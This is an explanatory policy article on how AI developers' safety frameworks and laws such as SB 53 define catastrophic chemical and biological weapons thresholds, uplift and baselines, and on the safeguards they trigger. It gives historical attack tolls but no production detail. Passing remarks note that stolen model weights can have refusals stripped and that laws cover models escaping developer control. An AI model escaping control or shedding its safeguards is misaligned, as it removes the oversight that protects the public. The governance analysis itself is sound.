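# How AI risk assessments decide which chemical and biological weapons count as catastrophic, and what that means for restricting models

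## What an AI weapons threshold decides

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions and carry out tasks in almost any subject, including chemistry and biology. Knowledge that helps a student follow a laboratory protocol or a company develop a vaccine could also help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore test whether new models could give such help, and several have published capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or justify not doing so. These thresholds usually concern weapons that can cause severe or catastrophic harm, so someone has to decide which chemical and biological weapons count.

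The choice has practical effects. If the class is wide, the developer restricts answers across a larger part of chemistry and biology, and legitimate researchers lose some use of the model. If it is narrow, more of the subject stays open to everyone, including the few people with bad intentions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the first policies of this type, made the point in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: whether such a policy does more good than harm depends on which categories of weapon count as "catastrophically damaging", and on how much risk each of them carries. (Karnofsky's spouse is the president of Anthropic, and he discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

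### The model as an expert adviser

Much information about dangerous chemicals and microbes was public long before chatbots existed, so early sceptics argued that a model could tell a bad actor nothing that a search engine could not. Developers worry more about advice. In Karnofsky's account, a capable enough model could stand in for a human expert who follows one person's project from start to finish, looks at pictures and video of the work, and answers questions as they come up. Unlike a search engine, an adviser can tell a novice which page matters and what has gone wrong.

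In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, described "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer and searching for the pieces. Some evidence also suggests that models have part of what scientists call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally get only by working in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, since overtaken by newer models, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The study tested only the model's answers, which a person would still have to act on.

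The adviser matters because few people today have the training to make such a weapon, and even fewer of them would want to. If, to use invented numbers, one person in ten million would attempt a mass attack, a group of 30,000 trained specialists would contain 0.003 such people on average, while a population of 300 million would contain 30. A model that gave everyone in that population a specialist's competence would raise the average number of people with both the intent and the skill from 0.003 towards 30.

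This simple version of the fear may overstate how much a lack of skill prevents attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker would still face technical, operational and motivational barriers. Bengio and colleagues report that specialists still disagree about whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly makes experts more efficient.

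### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the usual term for the increase in a person's chance of making and using a weapon that comes from using an AI model. Measuring it requires a counterfactual baseline, which is what the same person could do without the model, for example with a search engine and textbooks. If someone's chance of success is 1% with the internet alone and 3% with the model as well, the uplift is two percentage points. The same change can be described as a tripling, which sounds worse. But tripling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves it tiny, so it helps to know both the percentage-point increase and the ratio.

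*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A model that confidently gives wrong advice could leave a novice worse off than a textbook would.

A larger difficulty is that the baseline moves. Anthropic's early policy measured added risk against what people could get from search engines and textbooks at the time. Another developer's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Those tools might well include other AI models, particularly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Guerra's team at RAND tested several of these and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models.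 A new commercial model adds little to a baseline that includes them. But if every developer measures only what its model adds to those already available, each can truthfully report a small uplift while the total keeps growing. Developers can avoid this by fixing the baseline to a date. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) does so in one of its proposed thresholds, which uses a top expert team "as of 2023" as the standard.

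In principle, researchers could measure uplift directly by giving determined people without relevant expertise some time, money and basic equipment, letting half of them use the model, and comparing how many in each half succeed in making the weapon. That experiment would be too dangerous to run, so researchers use harmless tasks of similar difficulty and then have to argue about how well success at those tasks predicts success at making the weapon.

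### If-then commitments

Most company policies on this subject are what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. If an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model's release or further development until they are. His standard example is a model that can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then make sure ordinary users can't easily get that help from it.

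A testable threshold has to specify who the novice is, how likely success must be, and which weapon is in question. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests a novice with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10%. It says only that the weapon's damage must be catastrophic, and a footnote leaves the precise cut-off open. A weapon generally counts as catastrophically damaging if its plausible harm passes a stated cut-off in deaths or money, but the cut-off varies between documents.

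OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. High covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers models that could open unprecedented new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. These terms may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

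People who disagree about when AI models will become dangerous can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who expect none have agreed to little more than a programme of tests. The difficulty is establishing whether a model has met the condition. Tests are generally easier than the task they stand in for, so a poor score is reassuring but a good score proves rather little, and no test can fully rule out a capability. Developers allow for this by leaving a margin. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A threshold can therefore trigger restrictions before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

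Enforcement is also weak because most of these commitments are voluntary, and careful developers may fall behind less careful competitors. Laws have begun to address this. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### What the safeguards are

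Developers build safeguards into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests, and some leave data on pathogens out of the training material. Outside the model, separate models called classifiers scan prompts and answers and block those in a restricted subject, while staff and software watch accounts for suspicious patterns of use. These measures also hinder legitimate scientists, so developers have added trusted access, which lifts some restrictions for vetted users such as biomedical researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such schemes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

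A developer who blocks harmful questions also blocks some useful ones, because the two overlap. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told The Irish Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also used to create "an antidote or a vaccine".

All controls on use depend on only the developer having the model's parameters. A thief who copies them can remove the model's refusals, so security against theft is also a safeguard. The developer of an open-weight model has given the parameters away and can no longer enforce any controls. But open models also have large benefits for research and for people who do not want to depend on a few companies, so this loss of control does not settle the case against open release. Karnofsky allows that some risks might justify restricting a company's own service but not giving up open models altogether.

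Governments and suppliers can also act outside the model. The strategy Guerra describes for RAND combines control over information with screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace it. The effect of restricting models depends partly on how well these other defences work.

### Five categories of weapon

Risk assessments sort the weapons into broad classes:

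- **Transmissible pathogens** are disease-causing microbes that pass from person to person.
- **Non-transmissible pathogens** cause disease in the people they reach but rarely or never pass between people.
- **Toxins** are poisons that living things produce.
- **Chemical agents** are manufactured poisons, such as nerve agents.
- **Novel agents** are new or substantially altered agents of any kind.

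An estimate of harm depends most on whether the harm stops with the people exposed or spreads from person to person. A chemical agent, a toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen can harm only the people the attack itself reaches. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, it killed 13 people and injured thousands. A transmissible pathogen can spread beyond the people first exposed. If each case leads on average to more than one further case, the outbreak grows until immunity, changes in behaviour or medical countermeasures stop it. For comparison, the Covid-19 pandemic caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer.

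Novel agents fit awkwardly in this list because the category is based on how well people know an agent, not on whether it spreads. It includes new toxins, which have the same limit as other toxins, and new transmissible pathogens, which have no such limit. Developers keep the category separate mainly because different people are involved, since help with known weapons matters most for novices, while help with new ones matters more for experts and state programmes.

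### Expected harm and the value of a safeguard

To compare weapons that differ this much, risk analysts multiply three quantities:

*Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

"Expected" here means an average over many years, in most of which nothing may happen. As an invented example, one attempt every ten years with a 1% chance of killing a million people comes to 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year. Two attempts a year, each with a 50% chance of killing 20 people, come to 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20. A rare but very large harm can therefore outweigh a frequent small one.

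AI's share of this harm is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. If the model changes only the chance of success, this difference equals attempts × uplift × harm per success. With one attempt a year, an uplift of two percentage points and 1,000 deaths per success, that is 20 deaths a year. But a model might also lead more people to try, or make a successful attack worse. Uplift studies measure neither effect, so an estimate based on them alone could be too low.

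A safeguard is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs:

*Net value of a safeguard = expected harm from AI × share prevented − cost of the safeguard, including lost beneficial use*

Karnofsky states the same test in words and calls it "a high bar", because delaying or restricting useful applications can be expensive. A safeguard that prevents half of the harm breaks even only when the harm is twice the safeguard's cost. The harm and the cost must also be in the same unit, so official analyses convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, the amount assigned to one expected death.

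The inputs are all hard to estimate. Statistics on past catastrophes cannot show how likely one is when it depends on technology nobody has had before. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in one produces a tenfold error in the result. This is most troubling for rare, very large harms, where the result depends on a small probability that nobody has observed. Karnofsky proposes forecasting panels, experiments with human advisers and historical cases as partial remedies, but still expects judgement to play a large part.

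The net value of a safeguard can also differ between categories. An analyst deciding whether to add chemical agents to a classifier that already covers transmissible pathogens should compare the additional harm prevented with the additional legitimate chemistry blocked. If the analyst pools all the categories, the expected harm from pandemics can make almost any restriction look worthwhile, including one that does nothing about pandemics.

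Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, object to focusing almost entirely on pandemics. They argue that chemical weapons and non-transmissible agents could still kill many people, and that such attacks are more probable. The technical work also differs, so a test about viruses is a poor guide to what a model can do with chemistry. They add that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be practicing for a biological one. Their opinion article gives no figures, but if they are right about this, monitoring for chemical misuse would also prevent some biological harm, and a calculation that treated the two categories separately would undervalue that monitoring.

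## How companies and laws define a catastrophic weapon

An analyst who weighs safeguards separately for each weapon category must first know which weapons count as catastrophic. Company policies and laws define these weapons in a sentence or two. Each definition specifies up to five things: who receives the model's help, which weapons the help concerns, what the same person could have done without the model, how much the model must add, and how much harm the weapon could do. If the drafters left one of these unspecified, whoever applies the definition has to decide it later, perhaps after a model is finished and ready for release.

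### Karnofsky's cut-offs

AI developers did not explain how they arrived at their first thresholds. Karnofsky tried to supply some reasoning in his December 2024 paper. He calls the thresholds "tripwires" and proposes two for chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the threshold for non-experts if it can advise a college-educated person with moderate time and money but no deep expertise as effectively as a human specialist could. That advice must give the person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could plausibly be "catastrophically damaging". A model crosses the threshold for governments if it can bring several moderately resourced state programmes up to the standard that a well-resourced team of top experts could meet in 2023. Karnofsky is concerned about proliferation here, because working with a model could be easier and less risky for a secret programme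 than recruiting leading scientists. If more countries had such weapons, a war or an accidental release might become more likely.

Nobody had the figures for his test of whether safeguards prevent more damage than they cost, so he used cut-offs. He looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion. Those phrases are open to interpretation, but if they meant, hypothetically, 1% and 10%, each cut-off would correspond to an expected loss of $1 billion. For comparison, the NotPetya ransomware attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and Covid-19 cost trillions.

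The damage also has to stay high after people react to the threat. Karnofsky gives the example of AI-assisted fraud, where banks would respond to the first wave by improving their detection, so the total loss might never become very large. By the same reasoning, a series of small attacks should count for less than one large attack with the same death toll, because police and suppliers can respond after the first small attack.

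After talking with company teams, specialists and the American and British AI safety institutes, he and his collaborators informally estimated the damage from each threat, with and without safeguards. None of this threat modelling had led to an in-depth public report. He calls the process "not near sufficient" and acknowledges that further analysis may undermine the case for any of the tripwires. His financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI are another reason for someone else to check the estimates.

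The tripwire for non-experts is less well supported for chemical weapons than for pathogens. Karnofsky justifies it with the cost of Covid-19, citing United Nations figures for lost economic output. That is a good reason to include a pathogen that spreads from person to person, but the main text gives no separate damage estimate for chemical weapons. The words "catastrophically damaging" should exclude any chemical weapon too small to qualify, but only if someone applies them to each weapon in the category.

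### The definitions in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) sets two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of catastrophic potential.

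OpenAI similarly distinguishes two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

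This wording dates from April 2025 and may not survive the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The immediate cause was cybersecurity, as the rewrite came after an unreleased model called Astra neared the Critical level for cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, still applied the framework, and the company was still using the High and Critical labels in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage of use.

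Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold, which Karnofsky quotes, covered only biology. A model met it by significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. The September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a broader threshold, called chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift level 1. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

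California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, including expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, omits the ban and largely follows California's definition.

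The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets no casualty threshold, requires signatories to assess the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve.

| Definition | Who receives help | Weapons | Baseline | How much help | How much harm |
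|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, non-experts | College-educated people without deep expertise | Chemical or biological | Public sources, no expert adviser | Equal to a human expert's; substantial chance of success | "Catastrophically damaging"; $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood |
| Karnofsky, states | Moderately resourced state programmes | Chemical or biological | Not stated | Enough to match a top team of 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction; same cut-offs |
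| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Chemical or biological | Not stated | "Significantly help" | "Catastrophic damages"; no number |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Novel chemical or biological | Best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known chemical or biological | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | "Severe harm" for the whole category: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars |
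| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Novel threats; regulated or novel biological threats if automated | Tools of 2021, for the whole category | Enables development, or does all of it | As for High; associated risk of millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People with low to medium resources | CBRN | No fixed date | Uplift in reference scenarios | "Severe"; no number |
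| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Anyone | CBRN | Public sources other than AI models | Expert-level; material contribution | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident |
| EU code of practice | Malicious actors | CBRN | Not stated | Significantly lowers barriers or raises impact | No number |

### Who receives the help, and compared with what

The choice of actor affects which safeguards make sense. Novices matter because there are so many of them, so the main task is to stop large numbers of people from getting dangerous answers. Anthropic followed this reasoning in May 2025, when it decided that the security standard for its novice threshold need not protect against sophisticated insiders, because the few employees who might be able to steal a model would add little to a risk that came from large numbers of users. For CB-2, the danger comes from a small number of capable teams, and one theft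 could be enough. Anthropic therefore recommends that the industry protect models at that level roughly to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, but it does not commit to doing so unilaterally.

Anthropic's description of the more capable actor has changed several times. In March 2025, three months after Karnofsky's paper, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", a phrase very close to his. By February 2026 the description covered threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. It now refers to a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A state programme could still fit, but so could a private group with enough money.

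The dates in the baseline column help keep the baseline from moving. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so it has to count nearly everything that chatbots have added since. A new model could therefore reach High even if it only matches a free competitor. CB-2's baseline is similarly a world in which people had access only to the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 has much the same effect without a date, because it excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Information available only from another company's chatbot still counts.

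CB-1 has no such reference point, although Anthropic's 2023 policy did. Under the current text, someone could argue that a model that adds little to what competitors' models already offer does not "significantly help" anyone. Anthropic limits this argument by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks in its regular risk reports, even when its own contribution is small. If it relies heavily on competitors' models to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

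Most definitions are weakest on how much help a model must give to count. "Significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial" could each describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 60%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic's policy at the time 25% for quantitative definition, because only one of its AI research thresholds included figures. CB-2 is now somewhat more definite, at least about the standard of comparison. The model must do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and Anthropic suggests "hundreds" as the size of that group.

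Vaguely worded thresholds did little harm while models failed even the easy tests. Once models pass those, developers need harder tests and must know exactly what they are testing for. Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit evaluation", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For the non-expert threshold, the model might guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. For the state threshold, he points to the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A model that does well on a limit evaluation might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test would remain to show that, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably act as if the risk were real.

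### Chemical and biological weapons in one class

Every definition in the table groups chemical and biological weapons together, and none sets a separate harm threshold for chemical weapons. OpenAI comes closest to distinguishing them, in a footnote that promises safeguards against both but gives priority to biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe. It uses the biological results to judge the whole category. A model could therefore reach High for "biological and chemical" capability without anyone having established what it can do in chemistry. A model that is weak in biology but strong in chemistry could also stay below High. Hersman and Nelson's objection that a test about viruses is a poor guide to chemistry applies here.

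OpenAI applies the harm requirement to a whole category, not to each threat within it. To be tracked, an area such as "biological and chemical" needs at least one plausible threat that could cause severe harm. There must also be a causal route from AI to the harm, developers must be able to measure the capability, the outcome must be impossible with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Once the area qualifies, the High threshold covers "known biological or chemical threats" in general. A pandemic pathogen is enough to qualify the area, and chemical threats are then covered whether or not they could cause severe harm on their own.

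Under Anthropic's current CB-1 threshold, the weapon itself must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the general pledge concerned models "capable of causing catastrophic harm", but the weapons threshold at the time, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covered help to create and deploy CBRN weapons of any size. Read literally, it included a crude chemical device that could hurt only a few people. In February 2026, Anthropic added the requirement about catastrophic damage and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold. OpenAI had already moved those two categories to a list of subjects for further research.

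The laws and the EU code still group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in one class, and developers who follow them have to do the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, lists CBRN as a single systemic risk, although the company's own thresholds no longer treat the four together.

One recent proposal does drop chemical weapons from testing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations for governments, proposes that developers test for four kinds of risk. Apart from cyber operations, the only weapons on the list are biological. The company chose risks whose harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI in the near term. It doesn't explain why chemical weapons are left out, and its own policy still covers them. The framework also recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, whose definition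 includes chemical weapons. A government that followed the proposal as written would therefore include chemical weapons in its definition but not require developers to test for them.

### How much harm counts

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Karnofsky's cut-offs all include numbers. So does OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. CB-2 instead uses a comparison with Covid-19. CB-1, Google DeepMind's threshold and the EU code use only an adjective or a general description.

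These thresholds are easier to compare if each death counts as $10 million, a round figure of the same order as the values US agencies use for a statistical life. California's 50 deaths are then worth $0.5 billion. Karnofsky's lower cut-off of $10 billion corresponds to 1,000 deaths, and his upper one to 10,000. OpenAI's "thousands" must mean at least 2,000 deaths, or $20 billion. Its alternative test, hundreds of billions of dollars, is equivalent to at least 20,000 deaths, ten times as many. An attack that killed 3,000 people would therefore meet OpenAI's definition, but one that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would not. The pandemic behind CB-2 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, equivalent to $70 trillion to $130 trillion.

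An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophic event under California's law if a model had given expert-level help. It would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, Karnofsky's cut-offs and CB-2, unless its economic effects were enormous. The CB-1 threshold for a chemical weapon is unclear from Anthropic's wording. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as covering the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 200 people, or even 2,000, seems unlikely to meet that description. But the description explains the term for the whole policy, and CB-1 requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

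OpenAI's definition has become more precise. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". In 2025, the company replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and "many individuals" with "thousands of people". Fifty deaths might have met the earlier wording but would fall short of the new number. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address lesser harms. A request for help with a small poisoning can therefore violate a company's ordinary usage rules even though the harm would be too small to count as catastrophic.

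### The rewording of CB-2

Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, three months after introducing the previous wording. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors to make and use weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. The new version requires more of the model, which must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process, but the weapon now only has to be comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

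Two hypothetical cases show how this could alter a decision. In the first, a model doubles a team's chance of developing a weapon ten times as damaging as Covid-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist for one stage of the work. That model would probably have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the present one. In the second, a model fully replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as damaging as Covid-19. That model would cross the present threshold but would not have crossed the February one.

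Anthropic (2026) said it made the revision to "better track the threat model of concern". In a later document on its Claude Opus 4.8 model, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company called the change a clarification of its original intent. It also said it believed its earlier arguments for why particular models had not crossed CB-2 would still hold under the new wording. This follows if the argument was that a model could not give significant help, since replacing a top specialist is harder than giving such help, but not if the argument was that the resulting weapon would be no worse than Covid-19. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms, also notes that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers or regulators might disagree.

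### Why the laws draw the line at 50 people

Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people, which is 140,000 times California's threshold of 50 people. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap between the companies' definitions and the laws, since Anthropic uses the pandemic as its standard only for novel weapons, and OpenAI's threshold is in the thousands. Even so, the laws set far lower thresholds than any company definition that includes a number.

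Most of the gap between the thresholds makes sense given what each one triggers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, but it does not forbid them to release a model. A company threshold can lead to much more expensive action. At CB-1, Anthropic maintains classifiers, vetted exemptions, continual testing and extra security. At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If, to use invented figures, a reporting duty cost $10 million a year and a restriction cost $1 billion in lost research, the restriction would have to prevent a hundred times as much harm to be worthwhile. Someone could therefore consistently favour a threshold of 50 people for reporting and several thousand for restriction.

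A law also needs a threshold that officials and courts can apply. They can count deaths, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Legislators also chose the number to cover more than chemical and biological weapons. It applies when a model commits a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control, and such an incident might kill dozens of people rather than thousands.

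The legal test is harder to meet than its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries may suggest. The risk must be foreseeable and material, the model must contribute materially and provide expert-level help, and the harm must come from a single incident. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not meet the test, no matter how many people an attacker hopes to kill. The 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo killed 13 people, so it could have reached the threshold only if serious injuries were counted.

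Incentives may also explain part of the gap. A company bears the cost of its own restrictions but only a small share of the damage from an attack, which gives it a reason to prefer a high threshold. Anthropic is at least open about how it handles the two standards. It uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the word's plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents, so the same risk can count as catastrophic under California law but not under the company's main policy.

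The low threshold would matter more if legislators attached stronger powers to it. Anthropic sets out a definition in line with SB 53, along with options under which a government agency could fine a developer, ban it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Which models the public can use would then depend partly on the 50-person threshold, and the argument that reporting duties are light would no longer justify setting it so low. New York's original bill would have worked this way, with a threshold of 100 people.

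For now, a published definition of severe harm doesn't reliably predict what a model will refuse to discuss. A chemical weapon that could kill 200 people falls far below OpenAI's definition. But a model that gave novices meaningful help in making one could still reach OpenAI's High capability threshold, which covers known chemical threats without setting a minimum death toll for each.

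## How much harm each category of weapon could do

Applying one of these definitions requires an estimate of how much damage a weapon could do, but there are few past attacks to learn from. Analysts therefore also use accidents and natural epidemics that resemble an attack in some way, scenario studies of hypothetical attacks, and expert judgement. The results can differ enormously. The two most cited attacks killed 19 people between them, while one official scenario study estimated that a single attack could kill millions.

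### What past attacks did

Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). Many accounts still give an older count of 13 deaths. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* puts the cult's total at 27 deaths in more than a dozen attacks. Most of those people died either in the Tokyo attack or in a 1994 sarin attack on the city of Matsumoto, which killed eight.

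Anthrax bacteria belong to the category of non-transmissible pathogens. In 2001, someone posted letters containing them to American news organisations and politicians. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the US Justice Department, which concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, had acted alone.

Real attacks are valuable evidence because they include the mistakes, bad luck and medical treatment that a casualty model may leave out. But there are too few to show how bad the worst case could be. They don't give a reliable average either, because an attack that fails early causes no casualties and may never be recorded. AI thresholds also concern people who would have better advice than earlier attackers had.

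The harm also depends on who uses the weapon. Iraqi government forces killed several thousand people with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988, hundreds of times as many as Aum killed in Tokyo. Halabja would therefore matter much more to an analyst assessing state programmes than to one assessing novices.

Several biosecurity specialists who spoke to The Irish Times about AI cited the Aum cult as an example of the kind of group they worry about. But its best-known attack was chemical, so the death toll is a poor guide to how many people a transmissible pathogen could kill.

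### Accidents and epidemics as stand-ins

The closest comparison for chemical agents is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people within days and more in the years that followed. For non-transmissible pathogens, it is the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66. These accidents prove that harm on this scale is physically possible, but not that an attacker could reproduce it, since a factory or a military programme handles far more material than a small group could easily make. They could also understate the danger of an attack, because nobody was trying to hurt people.

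Covid-19 is the usual stand-in for a transmissible pathogen, whatever its origin. Estimates of its death toll have risen from the 7 to 13 million in the Carnegie Endowment primer to the 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 in WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). Excess deaths are those beyond the number predicted from earlier trends, so they include people who died because hospitals were full and people who died of Covid-19 without being tested. Governments reported only 7.0 million Covid-19 deaths over the same period. *Demographic Analysis of Mortality Changes Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic in Japan* cites earlier studies that estimated 14.9 to 15.9 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

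Any threshold that takes the Covid-19 pandemic as its standard, as Anthropic's CB-2 does, depends on which death toll it refers to. A weapon that killed 10 million people would exceed the pandemic's reported deaths but cause less than half the deaths in WHO's estimate. Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by specifying a number of deaths.

Estimates of COVID-19's economic cost also vary. National Academy of Medicine's *High Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action from G20* puts lost output worldwide at $10 trillion to $15 trillion. The figure comes from the panel, which the G20 convened in 2021 to advise on paying for pandemic preparedness and which published *Closing the Deal* in 2025. USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19's total cost to the economy in US will reach $14 trillion* gives about the same figure for the United States alone, based on a comparison of American output over 2020–2023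 with expected output without the pandemic. The United States accounts for only about a quarter of the world economy, so the two estimates must measure different things. They probably cover different periods and assume different growth without the pandemic.

Analysts can learn from Covid-19 how much harm a disease can do once it is spreading around the world, but little about whether someone with an AI model could start such a pandemic. A pandemic could also do more harm than Covid-19 did. Historians commonly estimate that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed around 50 million people, when the world had less than a quarter of its present population.

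### Scenario studies

Governments commission studies of hypothetical attacks so they can decide how much medicine to store before a real one. In 1993, the US Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, estimated that an anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. The upper estimate is about 23 times the lower one.

*The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (1997), by Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, models attacks on a major city's suburb with three different bacteria. It estimates a cost of $477.7 million to $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed, depending on the disease. With 100,000 people exposed, the least costly attack would fall below California's $1 billion threshold for property damage, even if its whole cost counted as property damage, and the most costly would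 exceed Karnofsky's lower threshold of $10 billion.

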